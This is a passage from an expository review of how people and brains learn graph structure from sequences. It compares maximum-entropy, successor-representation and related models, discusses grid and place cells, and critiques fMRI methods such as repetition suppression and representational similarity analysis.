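Lynn and colleagues also tried to observe the recall errors in a separate memory task, the n-back task. In this task, 150 people saw a random sequence of five letters and indicated for each letter whether it matched the one shown n steps earlier, with n set to 1, 2 or 3. Whenever someone reported a match, the researchers looked up when that letter had last appeared and counted how far this was from the correct position. They treated the distance as a sample of Δt. Pooled over everyone, the distances fell off exponentially with β = 0.32, close to the average of 0.30 from the key-pressing task. (The paper puts the uncertainty at 0.01 in one place and 0.1 in another.)

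This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If the five letters were equally likely and independent, the probability that a letter last appeared a given number of trials back would fall by a factor of 0.8 with each additional trial. Someone who reported matches at random would therefore also produce an exponential curve, with β = −ln 0.8, or 0.22. Lynn and colleagues describe no correction for this. Only the difference between 0.22 and 0.32 reflects memory, and the exponential shape alone is not evidence for the model. The agreement is also with the mean β from the key-pressing task, which is about six times the median.

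A comparison across people avoids some of these problems. After the n-back task, 88 participants responded to a random walk on the community graph. Those with more accurate memories in the n-back task tended to have a higher β on the graph, but the rank correlation was weak (0.28, p = 0.047), and the analysis excluded everyone whose fitted β was zero or infinite. Differences in general attentiveness could produce a correlation of that size, since an inattentive person would do badly in both tasks.

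### What the free-energy assumption adds

The long-run formula works with any P(Δt), not only the exponential one. Lynn and Bassett describe the estimate more generally, as a mixture of transitions over different distances, with longer ones counting for less. Communities emerge from any such mixture if the weights fall at a suitable rate. The free-energy argument only determines the shape of the decline, which depends on how we measure error. If we measured error by the square of the distance instead of the distance itself, the same argument would give a bell-shaped curve.

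A memory trace that loses a fixed fraction of its strength at each step would also produce an exponential decline, so a researcher could derive the same equations without using entropy. The free-energy assumption would add something to this account if it predicted when β changes. For instance, it implies that people should become more precise when accuracy brings a larger reward, and less precise when another task occupies their memory. Lynn and colleagues' experiments did not vary the reward for accuracy or the load on memory.

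### Other accounts of the same blur

The most direct rival explanation is based on the fading trace. In Benjamin and colleagues' version, each sound leaves activity that decays gradually, and the brain strengthens the association between a new sound and every earlier one whose activity has not yet faded. This is Hebbian learning, in which connections grow stronger between neurons that are active together. In a simulation of 50,000 sounds, the associations learned this way correlated above 0.99 with the maximum-entropy formula. *Long-Horizon Associative Learning Explains Human Sensitivity to Statistical and Network Structures* (Benjamin, Sablé-Meyer and colleagues, 2024) adds some support from magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic fields. The activity evoked by one tone overlapped with that of the tones after it and faded roughly exponentially.

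Response times cannot distinguish the fading-trace account from memory errors, because both lead to the same expectations. With a fading trace, the learner can know which item came last and still associate the new item with earlier ones. In the error account, the learner mistakes an earlier item for the last one, and the fitted values of β make this hard to take literally. At β = 0.30, the learner recalls the true predecessor only 26% of the time, and at β = 0.05 only 5% of the time. Participants had just pressed the keys for that item, so such frequent confusion seems implausible.

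In chunking models, learners store groups of items that repeatedly occur together in the same order, as people may do with the syllables of a word. Such a learner would reject any sequence that contained a new transition, even if all its items came from the same community. Benjamin and colleagues left chunking models out of their comparison because these models identify chunks and do not rate the familiarity of each transition. But simple chunking can't easily explain their finding that listeners accept new transitions inside a community.

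Lynn and colleagues mention that a Bayesian learner might combine information over several steps without misremembering anything, because it starts out believing that the next item may depend on more than the current one. On a random walk that belief is wrong, because the current item determines all the probabilities. With enough experience, a Bayesian learner should discover this and the slowdown at borders should disappear, whereas in the maximum-entropy model the slowdown remains however long the sequence is. Karuza and colleagues saw no detectable change in the slowdown within a session, which favours a lasting bias. But a session of 1,500 items shows each transition in each direction only about 25 times, so training over several days would be a stronger test.

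### Teaching a graph to an inaccurate learner

If people distort graphs in a predictable way, a teacher could compensate by showing them a different graph. Qian and colleagues asked which transition matrix a learner with a given β should see to learn the true one. The formula for Â can be solved for the input, but the solution often contains negative probabilities, which are impossible. They therefore kept the original links and searched for the weights that minimised the difference between the learned graph and the true one.

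On the 15-node community graph, the best strategy always made crossings between communities rarer. It strengthened the links between boundary and interior nodes for very inaccurate learners but weakened them for learners with β near 0.3. In simulations of random graphs with 200 nodes in five communities, reweighting helped most when about 92% of the links were inside communities.

The optimal weights weaken the links between communities, which people already find hardest to learn, because the measure of mismatch covers all transitions and most of them are inside communities. With these weights, learners acquire the communities almost perfectly and the connections between them poorly. A teacher who wanted students to see how two topics relate would need a different measure of success.

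Qian and colleagues also analysed ten linear algebra textbooks as graphs, where each node is a concept and links join concepts that appear in the same sentence. These graphs have a dense core of common concepts and a sparser periphery. The best strategy for them was usually to strengthen links between peripheral concepts and weaken links in the core, where an inaccurate learner forms many false associations.

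Those results assume unlimited study. When Qian and colleagues simulated shorter sequences, a perfect counter learned the 15-node graph better than an error-prone learner at every stage. But on two of the textbook graphs, the error-prone learner did better at first, perhaps because its errors fill in dense groups of links before it has seen every link.

In *Learning Dynamic Graphs, Too Slow*, Klishin, Christianson and colleagues (2022) used the same ten textbooks to study how limited time affects learning. Their simulated reader takes a random walk on a graph that grows as the book introduces new concepts and links. A reader who takes one step for every ten sentences has met barely half of the concepts by the end of the book, while one who takes ten steps per sentence finds new concepts almost as soon as they appear. Links take longer to learn than concepts because there are many more of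 them and each step can reveal only one.

Klishin and colleagues added three kinds of memory error. Their simulated reader could forget transitions, shuffle their order as in the maximum-entropy model, or keep returning to remembered transitions instead of following the book. All three made the effects of too little study worse. Shuffling mostly made it harder to learn links that the book had already presented, but it also let the reader anticipate, to a limited extent, links that the book would introduce later. Both teaching studies are simulations, so we do not yet know whether reweighted sequences help human students.

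## Why several models predict the same eigenvectors

The maximum-entropy estimate is a weighted average of powers of the transition matrix, with less weight on higher powers. Formulas of the same form arise in theories of reward learning, network analysis and statistics, without reference to memory errors. On the two 15-node graphs, all of these formulas give more weight to the same smooth eigenvectors.

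### One matrix behind five formulas

If a pattern v is an eigenvector of the transition matrix P with eigenvalue λ, multiplying it by P t times rescales it by $\lambda^t$. For any weighted sum of powers,

$$\Big(\sum_t w_t P^t\Big)v = \Big(\sum_t w_t \lambda^t\Big)v$$

The weights $w_t$ determine the pattern's strength but not its shape. The sum therefore works like an audio filter, which makes some frequencies quieter without creating new ones.

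The successor representation comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from reward. It adds up the expected visits to each state, and a visit t steps ahead counts for $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1:

$$M = I + \gamma P + \gamma^2P^2 + \dots = (I - \gamma P)^{-1}$$

The other formulas start from the adjacency matrix W, which has a 1 for each linked pair of nodes and a 0 elsewhere. Each entry of $W^t$ is the number of routes of t links between two nodes, including routes that visit a node more than once. Communicability takes a weighted sum of these counts over all lengths. The Katz version multiplies the count for length t by $a^t$, where a is a small number, and the exponential version divides it by t! (1 × 2 × … × t).

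The diffusion kernel measures how close two nodes are by how much heat spreads from one to the other along the links, and its parameter α sets how far the heat spreads. Its formula uses D, the diagonal matrix of node degrees. If every node has four links, W equals 4P and D − W equals 4(I − P), so all five formulas are functions of P.

| Model | Formula | Factor for an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ |
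|---|---|---|
| Maximum-entropy estimate | $(1-e^{-\beta})P(I-e^{-\beta}P)^{-1}$ | $(1-e^{-\beta})\lambda/(1-e^{-\beta}\lambda)$ |
| Successor representation | $(I-\gamma P)^{-1}$ | $1/(1-\gamma\lambda)$ |
| Katz communicability | $(I-aW)^{-1}$ | $1/(1-4a\lambda)$ |
| Exponential communicability | $e^{W}$ | $e^{4\lambda}$ |
| Diffusion kernel | $e^{-\alpha(D-W)}$ | $e^{-4\alpha(1-\lambda)}$ |

Some of these are the same formula under another name. Katz communicability with a = γ/4 is the successor representation, and the diffusion kernel with α = 1 is exponential communicability multiplied by a constant. The maximum-entropy estimate differs from the successor representation only because M also counts the visit that is happening now. If $\gamma = e^{-\beta}$, then

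$$\hat{A} = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}(M - I)$$

In *The hippocampus as a predictive map*, Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman (2017) point out that the successor representation has the same eigenvectors as the graph Laplacian, whatever the discount factor γ. Raising γ only shifts weight towards the smoother eigenvectors.

### What the filters keep

The numbers in this part are calculated from the graphs, not measured. The community graph has four distinct eigenvalues besides the eigenvalue of 1, which belongs to the constant pattern. Each filter in the table is scaled so that it multiplies the constant pattern by 1.

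| Eigenvalue of P | Number of eigenvectors | Maximum-entropy, β = 0.30 | Successor representation, γ = 0.74 | Diffusion kernel, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.892 | 2 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| 0.159 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| −0.25 | 8 | −0.05 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| −0.551 | 2 | −0.10 | 0.18 | 0.002 |
| Share of the differences between items due to the top pair | | 95% | 65% | over 99% |

The last row measures differences by the squared distances between items' codes, added up over all pairs of items. For a learner who counts transitions perfectly, the pair of eigenvectors that separates the communities accounts for 58% of these differences. Memory errors at β = 0.30 raise the share to 95%, because they leave that pair at about three quarters of its original size but shrink every other pattern to less than a third. (A factor's sign does not affect the distances.)

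The successor representation has a weaker signature at the same discount because counting the present visit adds the same amount to every eigenvector's weight. That makes each item distinct from all the others, including its neighbours. With γ = 0.95, the share rises to 91%.

On the three-by-five lattice, the maximum-entropy filter at β = 0.30 reduces the smoothest pair's eigenvalue from 0.655 to 0.33, and this pair accounts for 76% of the differences between items. On the ring that Lynn and colleagues used for their jump experiment, the smoothest waves have a factor of 0.50 after filtering and account for 88%. Worse memory, which corresponds to a lower β, makes the signature weaker but increases its share of the differences. At β = 0.05, the community pair accounts for 99% of them, but its factor falls to 0.29, which would make it harder to detect in noisy data.

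A high share is still poor evidence for a spectral code on the community graph, because a learner who stored only community labels would have a share of 96%.

### Graphs with unequal degrees

When nodes have different numbers of links, W is no longer a multiple of P, and P, W and D − W can have different eigenvectors. The simplest example is a chain of three nodes, where the middle node has two links and each end node has one. All three matrices have the eigenvector (1, 0, −1), which separates the two ends. The most rapidly varying eigenvector is (1, −1, 1) for P, (1, −1.41, 1) for W and (1, −2, 1) for D − W. The eigenvector of W with the largest eigenvalue is also no longer constant but (1, 1.41, 1), so the well-connected middle node is closer to the rest of the graph when closeness is measured by communicability.

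The maximum-entropy estimate and the successor representation still share their eigenvectors on such graphs, since both are functions of P. But their rows and columns differ, because a node with many links receives more visits than a node with few, so an experimenter comparing models must specify which matrix each model uses. This matters for *A map of abstract relational knowledge in the human hippocampal–entorhinal cortex* (Garvert, Dolan and Behrens, 2017), which used a graph whose nodes had different numbers of neighbours and found that a weighted sum of future states best predicted the data.

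### Can an experiment tell the mechanisms apart?

Almost any learner who combines information over several steps should show a spectral signature, so we can't infer from the signature why the learner combines it. Lynn and Bassett note that the same weighted sum follows from the free-energy principle, from the successor representation and from the temporal context model, in which memory ties each item to a running average of recent items. Lynn and colleagues say that their account involves shuffling the order of past items, whereas the successor representation involves planning several steps ahead. They ran their n-back memory test to distinguish the two.

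A learner can arrive at these eigenvectors without predicting anything. Suppose a neuron learns to change its firing as slowly as possible while still varying between items. On a random walk, the average squared change of an eigenvector from one step to the next is 2(1 − λ) times its variance, so the slowest patterns are the smoothest eigenvectors. *Slowness and Sparseness Lead to Place, Head-Direction, and Spatial-View Cells* (Franzius, Sprekeler and Wiskott, 2007) applied slowness learning to the simulated visual input of a moving animal. This produced a grid-like code for position and orientation. A further step of sparse coding, in which few neurons are active at once, turned that code into place fields.

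In principle, the sizes of the factors could distinguish the models even though the eigenvectors cannot, but the differences are small. On a ring of 15 nodes, each with two neighbours, the maximum-entropy filter at β = 0.30 gives factors of 0.73, 0.34 and 0.10 to the three smoothest pairs of waves. A diffusion kernel that matches the first factor gives 0.73, 0.30 and 0.08. An experiment would have to measure the contribution of the second pair to within a few hundredths, and anything that distorts the relation between the code and the measured response could produce a difference of that size.

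The early stages of learning may be more informative. An agent can learn the successor representation with the update

$$M(s_t,s') \leftarrow M(s_t,s') + \eta\,\big([s_t=s'] + \gamma M(s_{t+1},s') - M(s_t,s')\big)$$

where $s_t$ is the current state, $s'$ is any state whose visits the agent predicts, and η is the learning rate. The square bracket is 1 or 0, as in the counting rule for memory errors. Suppose that the agent meets items a, b and c in that order for the first time. When it moves from a to b, it updates its predictions from a with what it knows about b, which does not yet include c. It will predict c from a only after it has gone from a to b again.

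Under the memory-error account, the learner starts to associate a with c as soon as c appears. Responses during the first few passes through a graph could therefore distinguish this learner from a successor learner, although the two have nearly the same expectations after a long random walk. The test would not rule out a successor learner that also updates its predictions from recent earlier states, because that learner would also link a and c immediately.

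### Guessing values on a graph

Psychologists have tested the diffusion kernel as a model of how people use a graph to guess unknown values. In one experiment, participants saw artificial subway maps with passenger numbers at some stations. They estimated the number at another station and rated their confidence. The experimenters had arranged the numbers so that connected stations had similar values.

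The model combined the diffusion kernel with Gaussian process regression, which estimates an unknown value from known ones according to their similarity and calculates how uncertain each estimate is. It predicted both the guesses and confidence ratings better than several alternatives. In a second experiment, people searched for rewards among 64 options, and options linked on a graph gave similar rewards. The best model again used the diffusion kernel and added a bonus for uncertain options to encourage exploration.

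These results support the idea that people generalise smoothly over a graph, but they do not show that people learn a smooth code from sequences. In the subway task, participants could see the map, and the values varied smoothly along its links, so relying on smoothness was the right strategy.

### Place cells as a predictive map

Stachenfeld and colleagues proposed that the hippocampus encodes the successor representation. In their model, each place cell stands for one state and fires in proportion to the discounted number of visits the animal can expect to make there. The activity of all the cells while the animal is in one state is a row of M, and the place field of a single cell is a column.

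Such a code would be useful because the value of a state is the sum of the rewards in each place, weighted by how often the animal expects to visit that place from that state. If the food moves, the animal can recalculate all its values without relearning the environment. But the predicted visits depend on the animal's habits, so if the new reward calls for different movements, an animal that reuses its old predictions will at first get some values wrong.

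In an open room, the model produces ordinary round place fields, because an animal moving at random will soon visit the places around it. The model's predictions are more distinctive on a track where the animal always runs in one direction. A cell that predicts a location starts firing before the animal arrives, so its field should stretch backwards along the track, as it does in recordings from rats. Recorded place fields also change most near a newly inserted barrier, as they do in the model.

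Another result fits the model less well. Rats that swam around a ring-shaped pool to a hidden platform had more place fields near the platform, as the model predicts. The model also predicts that those fields should be larger than fields elsewhere, but they were no larger. Stachenfeld and colleagues call the theory an incomplete account of how reward affects place fields.

Models that share this formula can place the map in different brain regions. In de Cothi and Barry's (2020) *Neurobiological successor features for spatial navigation*, place cells compute a successor representation from boundary vector cells, which respond to walls at particular distances and directions. *Subicular spatial codes arise from predictive mapping* instead treats place cells as the input and locates the successor code in the subiculum, an output region of the hippocampus. This model, run on rodents' recorded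 paths, produced firing fields that stretched along walls and into corners, much like those of real subicular neurons.

Researchers have also proposed more than one way neurons could learn the map. *Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays* (2023) presents a network of spiking neurons. *Rapid learning of predictive maps with STDP and theta phase precession* (2023) relies on the fact that place cells tend to fire in a sweep from past to future positions within each cycle of a roughly 8 to 10 Hz brain rhythm. A learning rule sensitive to the order of spikes could turn these sweeps into predictions.

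*Impact of symmetry in local learning rules on predictive neural representations* (2025) examines how the symmetry of the learning rule affects predictive codes. This symmetry should hardly matter in experiments where people watch random walks. A random walk on an undirected graph has the same statistics forwards and backwards, so a rule that associates each item equally with its predecessors and successors would learn the same transition matrix as an asymmetric rule. Only sequences that favour one direction could reveal a difference.

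### Grid cells as eigenvectors

Stachenfeld and colleagues also suggested that grid cells in the entorhinal cortex encode the eigenvectors of the successor representation, M. This would reduce noise, because an animal with little experience has a patchy estimate of M, and rebuilding that estimate mostly from smooth eigenvectors fills in the gaps. Ordinary waves could also smooth the estimate, but they would blur predictions across walls. Eigenvectors of the transition matrix avoid this because the matrix has no transitions through walls.

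This account explains several effects of a room's shape on grid patterns. The patterns usually line up with the walls of a square room but take more variable orientations in a circular one. The eigenvectors do the same, because in a circle some of them can be rotated to any angle and stay equally smooth, just as any mixture of the two smoothest patterns on the community graph is equally smooth. Both recorded and simulated grids differ more between the left and right halves of a trapezoidal room than between those of a square one.

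Grid patterns in two connected compartments start out nearly identical and gradually merge over several days into a single pattern across both. The researchers who recorded the cells concluded that the grid was becoming a uniform measure of distance. Stachenfeld and colleagues argued that it was approaching a predictive map instead. They reproduced the change by simulating an animal that learns how the compartments connect, and their simulated patterns became less regular, as the recorded ones had.

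Many simulated eigenvectors look irregular rather than grid-like. Stachenfeld and colleagues identify them with the entorhinal cells that fail the usual test for grid cells. That is possible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because the theory can then accommodate both regular and irregular cells.

Even if every grid cell encoded an eigenvector, the population might not have a spectral signature. If all the eigenvectors were equally strong, every item would be equally far from every other, so the distances would not reflect the graph's structure. A signature appears only if the rapidly varying eigenvectors are weaker or absent in the population. Wave-like patterns in individual cells are therefore not enough to show that the population has a signature.

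### Why the patterns are hexagonal

A more serious problem is that the eigenvectors of a rectangular room do not form the hexagonal pattern of real grid cells. Their spacing can differ between the horizontal and vertical directions, whereas a grid cell's spacing is about the same in all directions.

Dordek, Soudry and colleagues (2016), in *Extracting grid cell characteristics from place cell inputs*, found a possible solution with a simple simulated network in which 625 inputs resembling place cells fed one output neuron. The learning rule made the output converge on the leading principal component of the inputs, the pattern that accounts for the most variation in them. The network learned a square pattern when connection strengths could be negative, and a hexagonal one when they could not. The constraint is realistic because most connections from the hippocampus to this part of the entorhinal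 cortex are excitatory.

Over about 1,500 simulations, the average score for resemblance to a hexagonal grid was 1.07 when negative values were ruled out and 0.30 when they were allowed. One intuition is that a hexagonal pattern, the sum of three waves at 60 degrees to each other, rises twice as far above zero as it falls below. A square pattern made of two waves rises and falls equally, so it loses more when it can't go below zero.

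Hexagons emerged only when the connections were non-negative and the inputs averaged zero. Place fields with a negative surround produced them, as did inputs that reflected changes in place-cell activity over time, but simple bell-shaped fields did not.

Stachenfeld and colleagues cite this work in reply to the objection about spacing. They argue that grid cells could still reduce the predictive map to a few smooth patterns under additional constraints. The reply is reasonable, but it weakens the original claim because the constrained patterns are no longer exact eigenvectors. The simulations also don't show how a whole population would divide the patterns among its cells, because each simulated network had only one output.

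### The Tolman-Eichenbaum machine

The successor representation also doesn't transfer to new items, because it describes relations between particular states. A successor learner that has learned a graph of 15 pictures has to start again when 15 new pictures appear on the same graph. *The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine* (Whittington, Muller and colleagues, 2020) presents a neural network that separates a graph's structure from the items that occupy it.

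One group of units, comparable to the medial entorhinal cortex, tracks the current position on the graph. Another, comparable to the lateral entorhinal cortex, represents the current item. A third, comparable to the hippocampus, combines the two into a memory. The connections that update position change slowly over many environments, while those that store memories change at every step, so the network can quickly learn which item is where.

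The network trains by predicting the next item in many environments that share a structure but contain different items. It eventually learns rules, such as that going south, east, north and west leads back to the start. In a new environment, it can then predict the result of a move it has never made if it has already visited the destination. In one illustration, 18 steps are enough to infer all 42 links of a small graph. The network also handles family trees. From the facts that Bob is Cat's brother and Cat is Fran's mother, it can infer that Fran is Bob's niece.

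When the network was trained on two-dimensional grids, many of its position units developed hexagonal or striped patterns. Whittington and colleagues say this happens because the position code must differ between places, to keep memories separate, but must be the same whenever the network returns to a place, whatever the route. The network develops patterns similar to eigenvectors without ever calculating them, which is another reason not to infer a mechanism from the patterns alone.

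When an animal enters a different environment, its place cells change their preferred locations, a process called remapping. Neuroscientists had generally regarded these changes as random. Because the model separates structure from content, it predicts that a place cell will tend to move to a location where the same grid cells are active as before.

Whittington and colleagues tested this with existing recordings of grid cells and place cells in two environments. For each pair, they measured the grid cell's firing at the centre of the place cell's field, and correlated these values between environments. With their stricter criteria for including cells, the correlation was 0.32 for 115 pairs in rats and 0.27 for 64 pairs in mice, both significantly above chance. The simulated network gave 0.31. These results are evidence against random remapping, but weaker evidence for this particular network,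 since other models in which grid cells help drive place cells could produce the same correlation.

It is also unclear how the network would learn the community graph. At every step, the network receives the action or relation that caused the transition, such as "north" or "parent". People who watch a random walk over abstract images get no such labels, and an image's four neighbours do not correspond to four consistent directions. Applying the model to these experiments would require explaining how it tracks position without action or relation labels.

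Some recent work combines the two approaches. *A predictive map learned from diverse entorhinal inputs* (2026) models a predictive map built from spatial signals in the medial entorhinal cortex and object and reward signals in the lateral part, and links this mixture to the reorganisation of place cells between contexts. If hippocampal activity does mix structure with content, some differences between items will be unrelated to the graph. Experimenters can average out those differences across participants by randomly assigning items to nodes, but the pattern in any one person's hippocampus could still differ substantially from the graph's eigenvectors.

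## How fMRI is used to infer a graph-shaped code

If a brain region codes neighbours on a graph similarly, the neurons that respond to one item should partly overlap with those that respond to its neighbours. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) cannot show this overlap directly, because it tracks blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. Barron, Garvert and Behrens (2016), in *Repetition suppression*, estimate that a typical voxel contains more than 100,000 neurons, so two items could produce the same response in a voxel through entirely different neurons. Researchers get around this either by measuring how the response to an item depends on the item before it, or by comparing patterns of activity across many voxels.

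### Repetition suppression

Neurons usually respond less to something they have just responded to. Suppose that items X and Z share some of their neurons and that X and Y share none. The response to X should then be weaker after Z than after Y. On a graph, the response to an item should be weakest just after one of its neighbours and grow as the preceding item gets farther away. The simplest analysis fits the response on trial t as

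$$y_t = b_0 + b_1\,d(x_{t-1},x_t) + \text{noise}$$

where d is the link distance between the previous item and the current one. A positive $b_1$ is the evidence for a graph-shaped code.

Garvert and colleagues trained people on a random walk over 12 objects and scanned them the next day, while seven of the objects were shown in random order. Each of the 42 possible transitions appeared 10 times in each of three runs, so differences between transitions could not come from how often they occurred in the scanner. Using seven objects instead of 12 left time to repeat each transition more often.

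The size of the suppression is only a rough guide to how many neurons two items share. Barron and colleagues describe neurons in the macaque temporal lobe that respond equally to two stimuli, A and B. These neurons are suppressed less when B follows A than when A is repeated, which suggests that suppression depends partly on the inputs two stimuli share. A region can also inherit suppression from the regions that send it input.

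Whether suppression appears also depends on the delay between stimuli. In one comparison, visual cortex showed suppression when a stimulus returned after 0.4 seconds but not after 6 seconds. Orbitofrontal cortex, above the eyes, showed it at both delays. Items in Garvert and colleagues' scanner task began about 3 seconds apart, so a region that showed no effect may have recovered from suppression between items.

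### Shared neurons or expectation

A rival explanation is that the brain responds less to whatever it expects. In an experiment that Barron and colleagues review, a face-selective area showed more suppression when 75% of trials were repetitions than when 25% were. *Overlapping multivoxel patterns for two levels of visual expectation* (2013) replicated this result.

Barron and colleagues argue that repetition and expectation have separate effects. Expectation reduced responses only when people were paying attention, while repetition reduced them regardless. In recordings of the brain's magnetic fields, the effect of repeating a tone appeared after 40 to 60 milliseconds and the effect of expecting it after 100 to 200. *Discrete Repetition Effects for Visual Words Compared to Faces and Animals* (2025) notes that fMRI is too slow to separate effects at these timescales. That study used scalp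 recordings and found no evidence that expectation changed repetition effects.

This evidence is less reassuring for graph experiments because it mostly concerns repetitions of the same stimulus, whereas graph experiments compare different items that people have learned to associate. Barron and colleagues also mention that neurons in the macaque temporal lobe respond more strongly when a sequence breaks a transition rule the animal has learned. This is closer to what happens when a distant object appears after a random walk has taught people to expect a near one.

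Showing all transitions equally often in the scanner gives people no reason to form new expectations, but it does not erase the expectations they learned the day before. The maximum-entropy model predicts that these weaken gradually with distance on the graph, so a response that changes gradually with distance could come from either expectation or shared neurons. Suppression can therefore show that a region's activity reflects the learned graph, but not that neighbouring items share neurons.

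### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares activity patterns instead of responses to successive items. *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, by Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), divides it into three steps. First, the researcher measures how much the activity patterns differ between each pair of items and puts the results in a dissimilarity matrix. Second, the researcher correlates this matrix with one that a model predicts, such as a table of link distances. Third, the researcher tests whether the correlation is reliable and whether one model fits better than another. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (2014) describes a common version in which the researcher computes a correlation for each participant and tests whether these correlations tend to be above zero.

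Noise makes any two measured patterns look different, even if the true patterns are identical. Cross-validation across scanner runs removes this bias. If $\hat{u}_i^{(1)}$ and $\hat{u}_i^{(2)}$ are the patterns for item i in two runs, each listing its activity in P voxels, the cross-validated squared distance between items i and k is

$$\hat{d}^{\,2}_{ik} = \frac{1}{P}\big(\hat{u}_i^{(1)}-\hat{u}_k^{(1)}\big)\cdot\big(\hat{u}_i^{(2)}-\hat{u}_k^{(2)}\big)$$

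If the noise in the two runs is independent, it adds zero to the product on average. When two items have the same true pattern, the estimates therefore scatter around zero, and some are negative.

The entries of a dissimilarity matrix are not independent observations. Seventeen items give 136 distances, and an unusual pattern for one item affects 16 of them. Schütt and colleagues deal with this by resampling whole items as well as people. They also show that the obvious way to resample items and people together counts the measurement noise three times, which makes it harder to detect real differences between models.

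### Four items in a line

Candidate graphs may differ only slightly. For example, suppose that items A, B, C and D are linked in a line, in that order. Linking A to D turns the line into a ring. The table gives the distances for each pair, and two other measures for the line. The communicability column uses the exponential version, where larger numbers mean closer items. The last column uses only the smoothest non-constant eigenvector of the transition matrix, which has the values 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.

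| Pair | Link distance, line | Link distance, ring | Communicability, line | Eigenvector distance, line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 1 | 1 | 1.38 | 0.5 |
| A–C | 2 | 2 | 0.64 | 1.5 |
| A–D | 3 | 1 | 0.19 | 2.0 |
| B–C | 1 | 1 | 1.57 | 1.0 |
| B–D | 2 | 2 | 0.64 | 1.5 |
| C–D | 1 | 1 | 1.38 | 0.5 |

The line and the ring differ only in the distance between A and D. In a suppression experiment with all 12 ordered transitions, only two would distinguish the graphs: A followed by D, and D followed by A. An analysis could find a clear relation to distance on the line from the other ten transitions alone, even though they fit the ring just as well.

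Different measures on the same graph are even harder to tell apart. On the line, link distance correlates at −0.98 with communicability and 0.94 with eigenvector distance. The measures differ mainly on the linked pairs, where communicability makes B and C the closest pair of all, while the eigenvector places them twice as far apart as A and B. The 15-node community graph has a similar problem, since link distance correlates at 0.76 with a model that only records whether two items belong to the same community.

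Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between items in a drawing of the graph. It equals link distance if the four items are drawn in a straight line, but drawing the links as three sides of a square would make A and D as close as neighbours. Garvert and colleagues calculated Euclidean distances from their own drawing of the graph, with every link the same length, and found that these distances could not account for the brain response. This is evidence against that layout, but participants never saw the drawing, and another flat layout might fit better.

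### From distances to a map

Multidimensional scaling represents each item in a table of distances as a point, usually on a plane, and moves the points until the distances between them match the table as closely as possible. Garvert and colleagues applied it to a seven-by-seven table of the average response to each object when it followed each of the others, treating a larger response as a greater distance.

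The method always returns a map, even if the brain represents no relations between the items. Suppose the brain distinguishes four items but represents them all as equally different, so that all six distances are equal. Four points that are all the same distance apart cannot fit on a plane, and the flat arrangement with the smallest squared error is a square, which looks like a ring. With a little noise in the distances, chance determines which items end up next to each other. There are three ways to order four items around a ring, so the map would show the correct order about a third of the time.

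A permutation test compares the map's fit to the true graph with its fit to other graphs. Four items are also too few for this test. They can be arranged in a line in only 12 ways, counting an order and its reverse as the same, so even if the true order fits best, the p-value cannot be smaller than 1/12, or about 0.08.

Seven objects give the test much more power. Garvert and colleagues compared their graph with all 68,295 ways of joining seven nodes into a connected graph with seven links. Only 0.28% of these graphs, or about 190, had link distances that fitted the map as well as the true graph's or better. This is strong evidence that the fit was not due to chance, but it does not single out the true graph. The map was also averaged over participants, so the test does not show how reliably a new group of people would produce the same map.

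### Confounds in training and scanning

On a random walk, items that are close on the graph also appear close together in time. Garvert and colleagues included both link distance and the average number of objects between two items in one regression, and only link distance predicted the response. This rules out average separation in time as the explanation. It doesn't rule out a fading memory trace, because such a trace depends mostly on short gaps, whereas long gaps strongly affect the average.

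Closeness in time causes a different problem if people watch the random walk in the scanner. The fMRI signal changes slowly, so patterns recorded soon after each other look alike whatever the person is viewing. In data described in *Replicability of representational similarity and its role in successful memory retrieval* (Yuksel, Shafer and colleagues, 2026), this autocorrelation lasted about 40 seconds. With an item every three seconds, that is about 13 items, longer than a random walk on the community graph usually stays in one community. RSA within a single run could therefore recover the communities even if people had learned nothing. Showing the items in random order in the scanner and comparing patterns across runs both guard against this.

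Items with more links appear more often in training, and familiar items can produce weaker brain responses. In *Repetition-related reductions in neural activity support improved behavior* (2026), 40 people showed weaker responses in several brain regions to pictures they had named about an hour before. An item's position on the graph could therefore affect the brain's overall response to it, even without a code for distance. Garvert and colleagues controlled for this by subtracting the average response to each object before they tested for an effect of distance.

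Randomly assigning pictures to nodes controls for most visual similarity, but visual similarity can still affect RSA when an object is compared with itself. In *An abstract relational map emerges in the human medial prefrontal cortex*, Baram, Nili and colleagues (2026) taught people two graphs, each with its own background colour, and compared patterns across runs. Some comparisons were between an object and itself on the same background. The model gives these a distance of zero, but a region that responded only to what was on the screen would also produce matching patterns. When the researchers removed these comparisons from one analysis, the p-value rose from 0.015 to 0.072.

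### Choosing where to look

An fMRI scan covers many thousands of voxels. If researchers pick the voxels with the strongest effect of distance and then measure the effect in the same data, the noise that helped those voxels stand out also inflates the estimate. Garvert and colleagues avoided this bias by splitting the distance effect into two statistically independent comparisons. They chose a region by comparing linked pairs with all other pairs, then tested whether its response differed between distances of two and three. They also swapped the roles of the two comparisons. In another test, they used a location from an earlier study of spatial navigation.

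Baram and colleagues acknowledge a selection bias in some of their follow-up tests. They also ran RSA in regions chosen from the suppression results, and they describe the two methods as independent sources of evidence. The two measure different things, but both used the same scans of the same people, so agreement between the methods is not a replication.

The entorhinal cortex is particularly hard to test with fMRI because it is small and lies near air-filled spaces in the skull, which distort the magnetic field and weaken the signal. Baram and colleagues mention this signal loss as a possible reason for finding no abstract code there. Smoothing the images also makes an effect harder to locate. Garvert and colleagues used an 8-millimetre filter, which mixes signals from the entorhinal cortex with those of its neighbours. In both studies, statistical significance also depended on the size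 of the search area. An effect in the left medial temporal lobe passed the 5% threshold after correction for a small mask of entorhinal cortex and subiculum, but narrowly missed it with a larger mask.

### How reliable are the measurements?

Garvert and colleagues scanned 23 people, and Baram and colleagues' final sample had 22. With 22 people, the average effect must be about 0.6 times the standard deviation between people for a standard test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Smaller effects will often go undetected, and those that reach significance will tend to look larger than they are.

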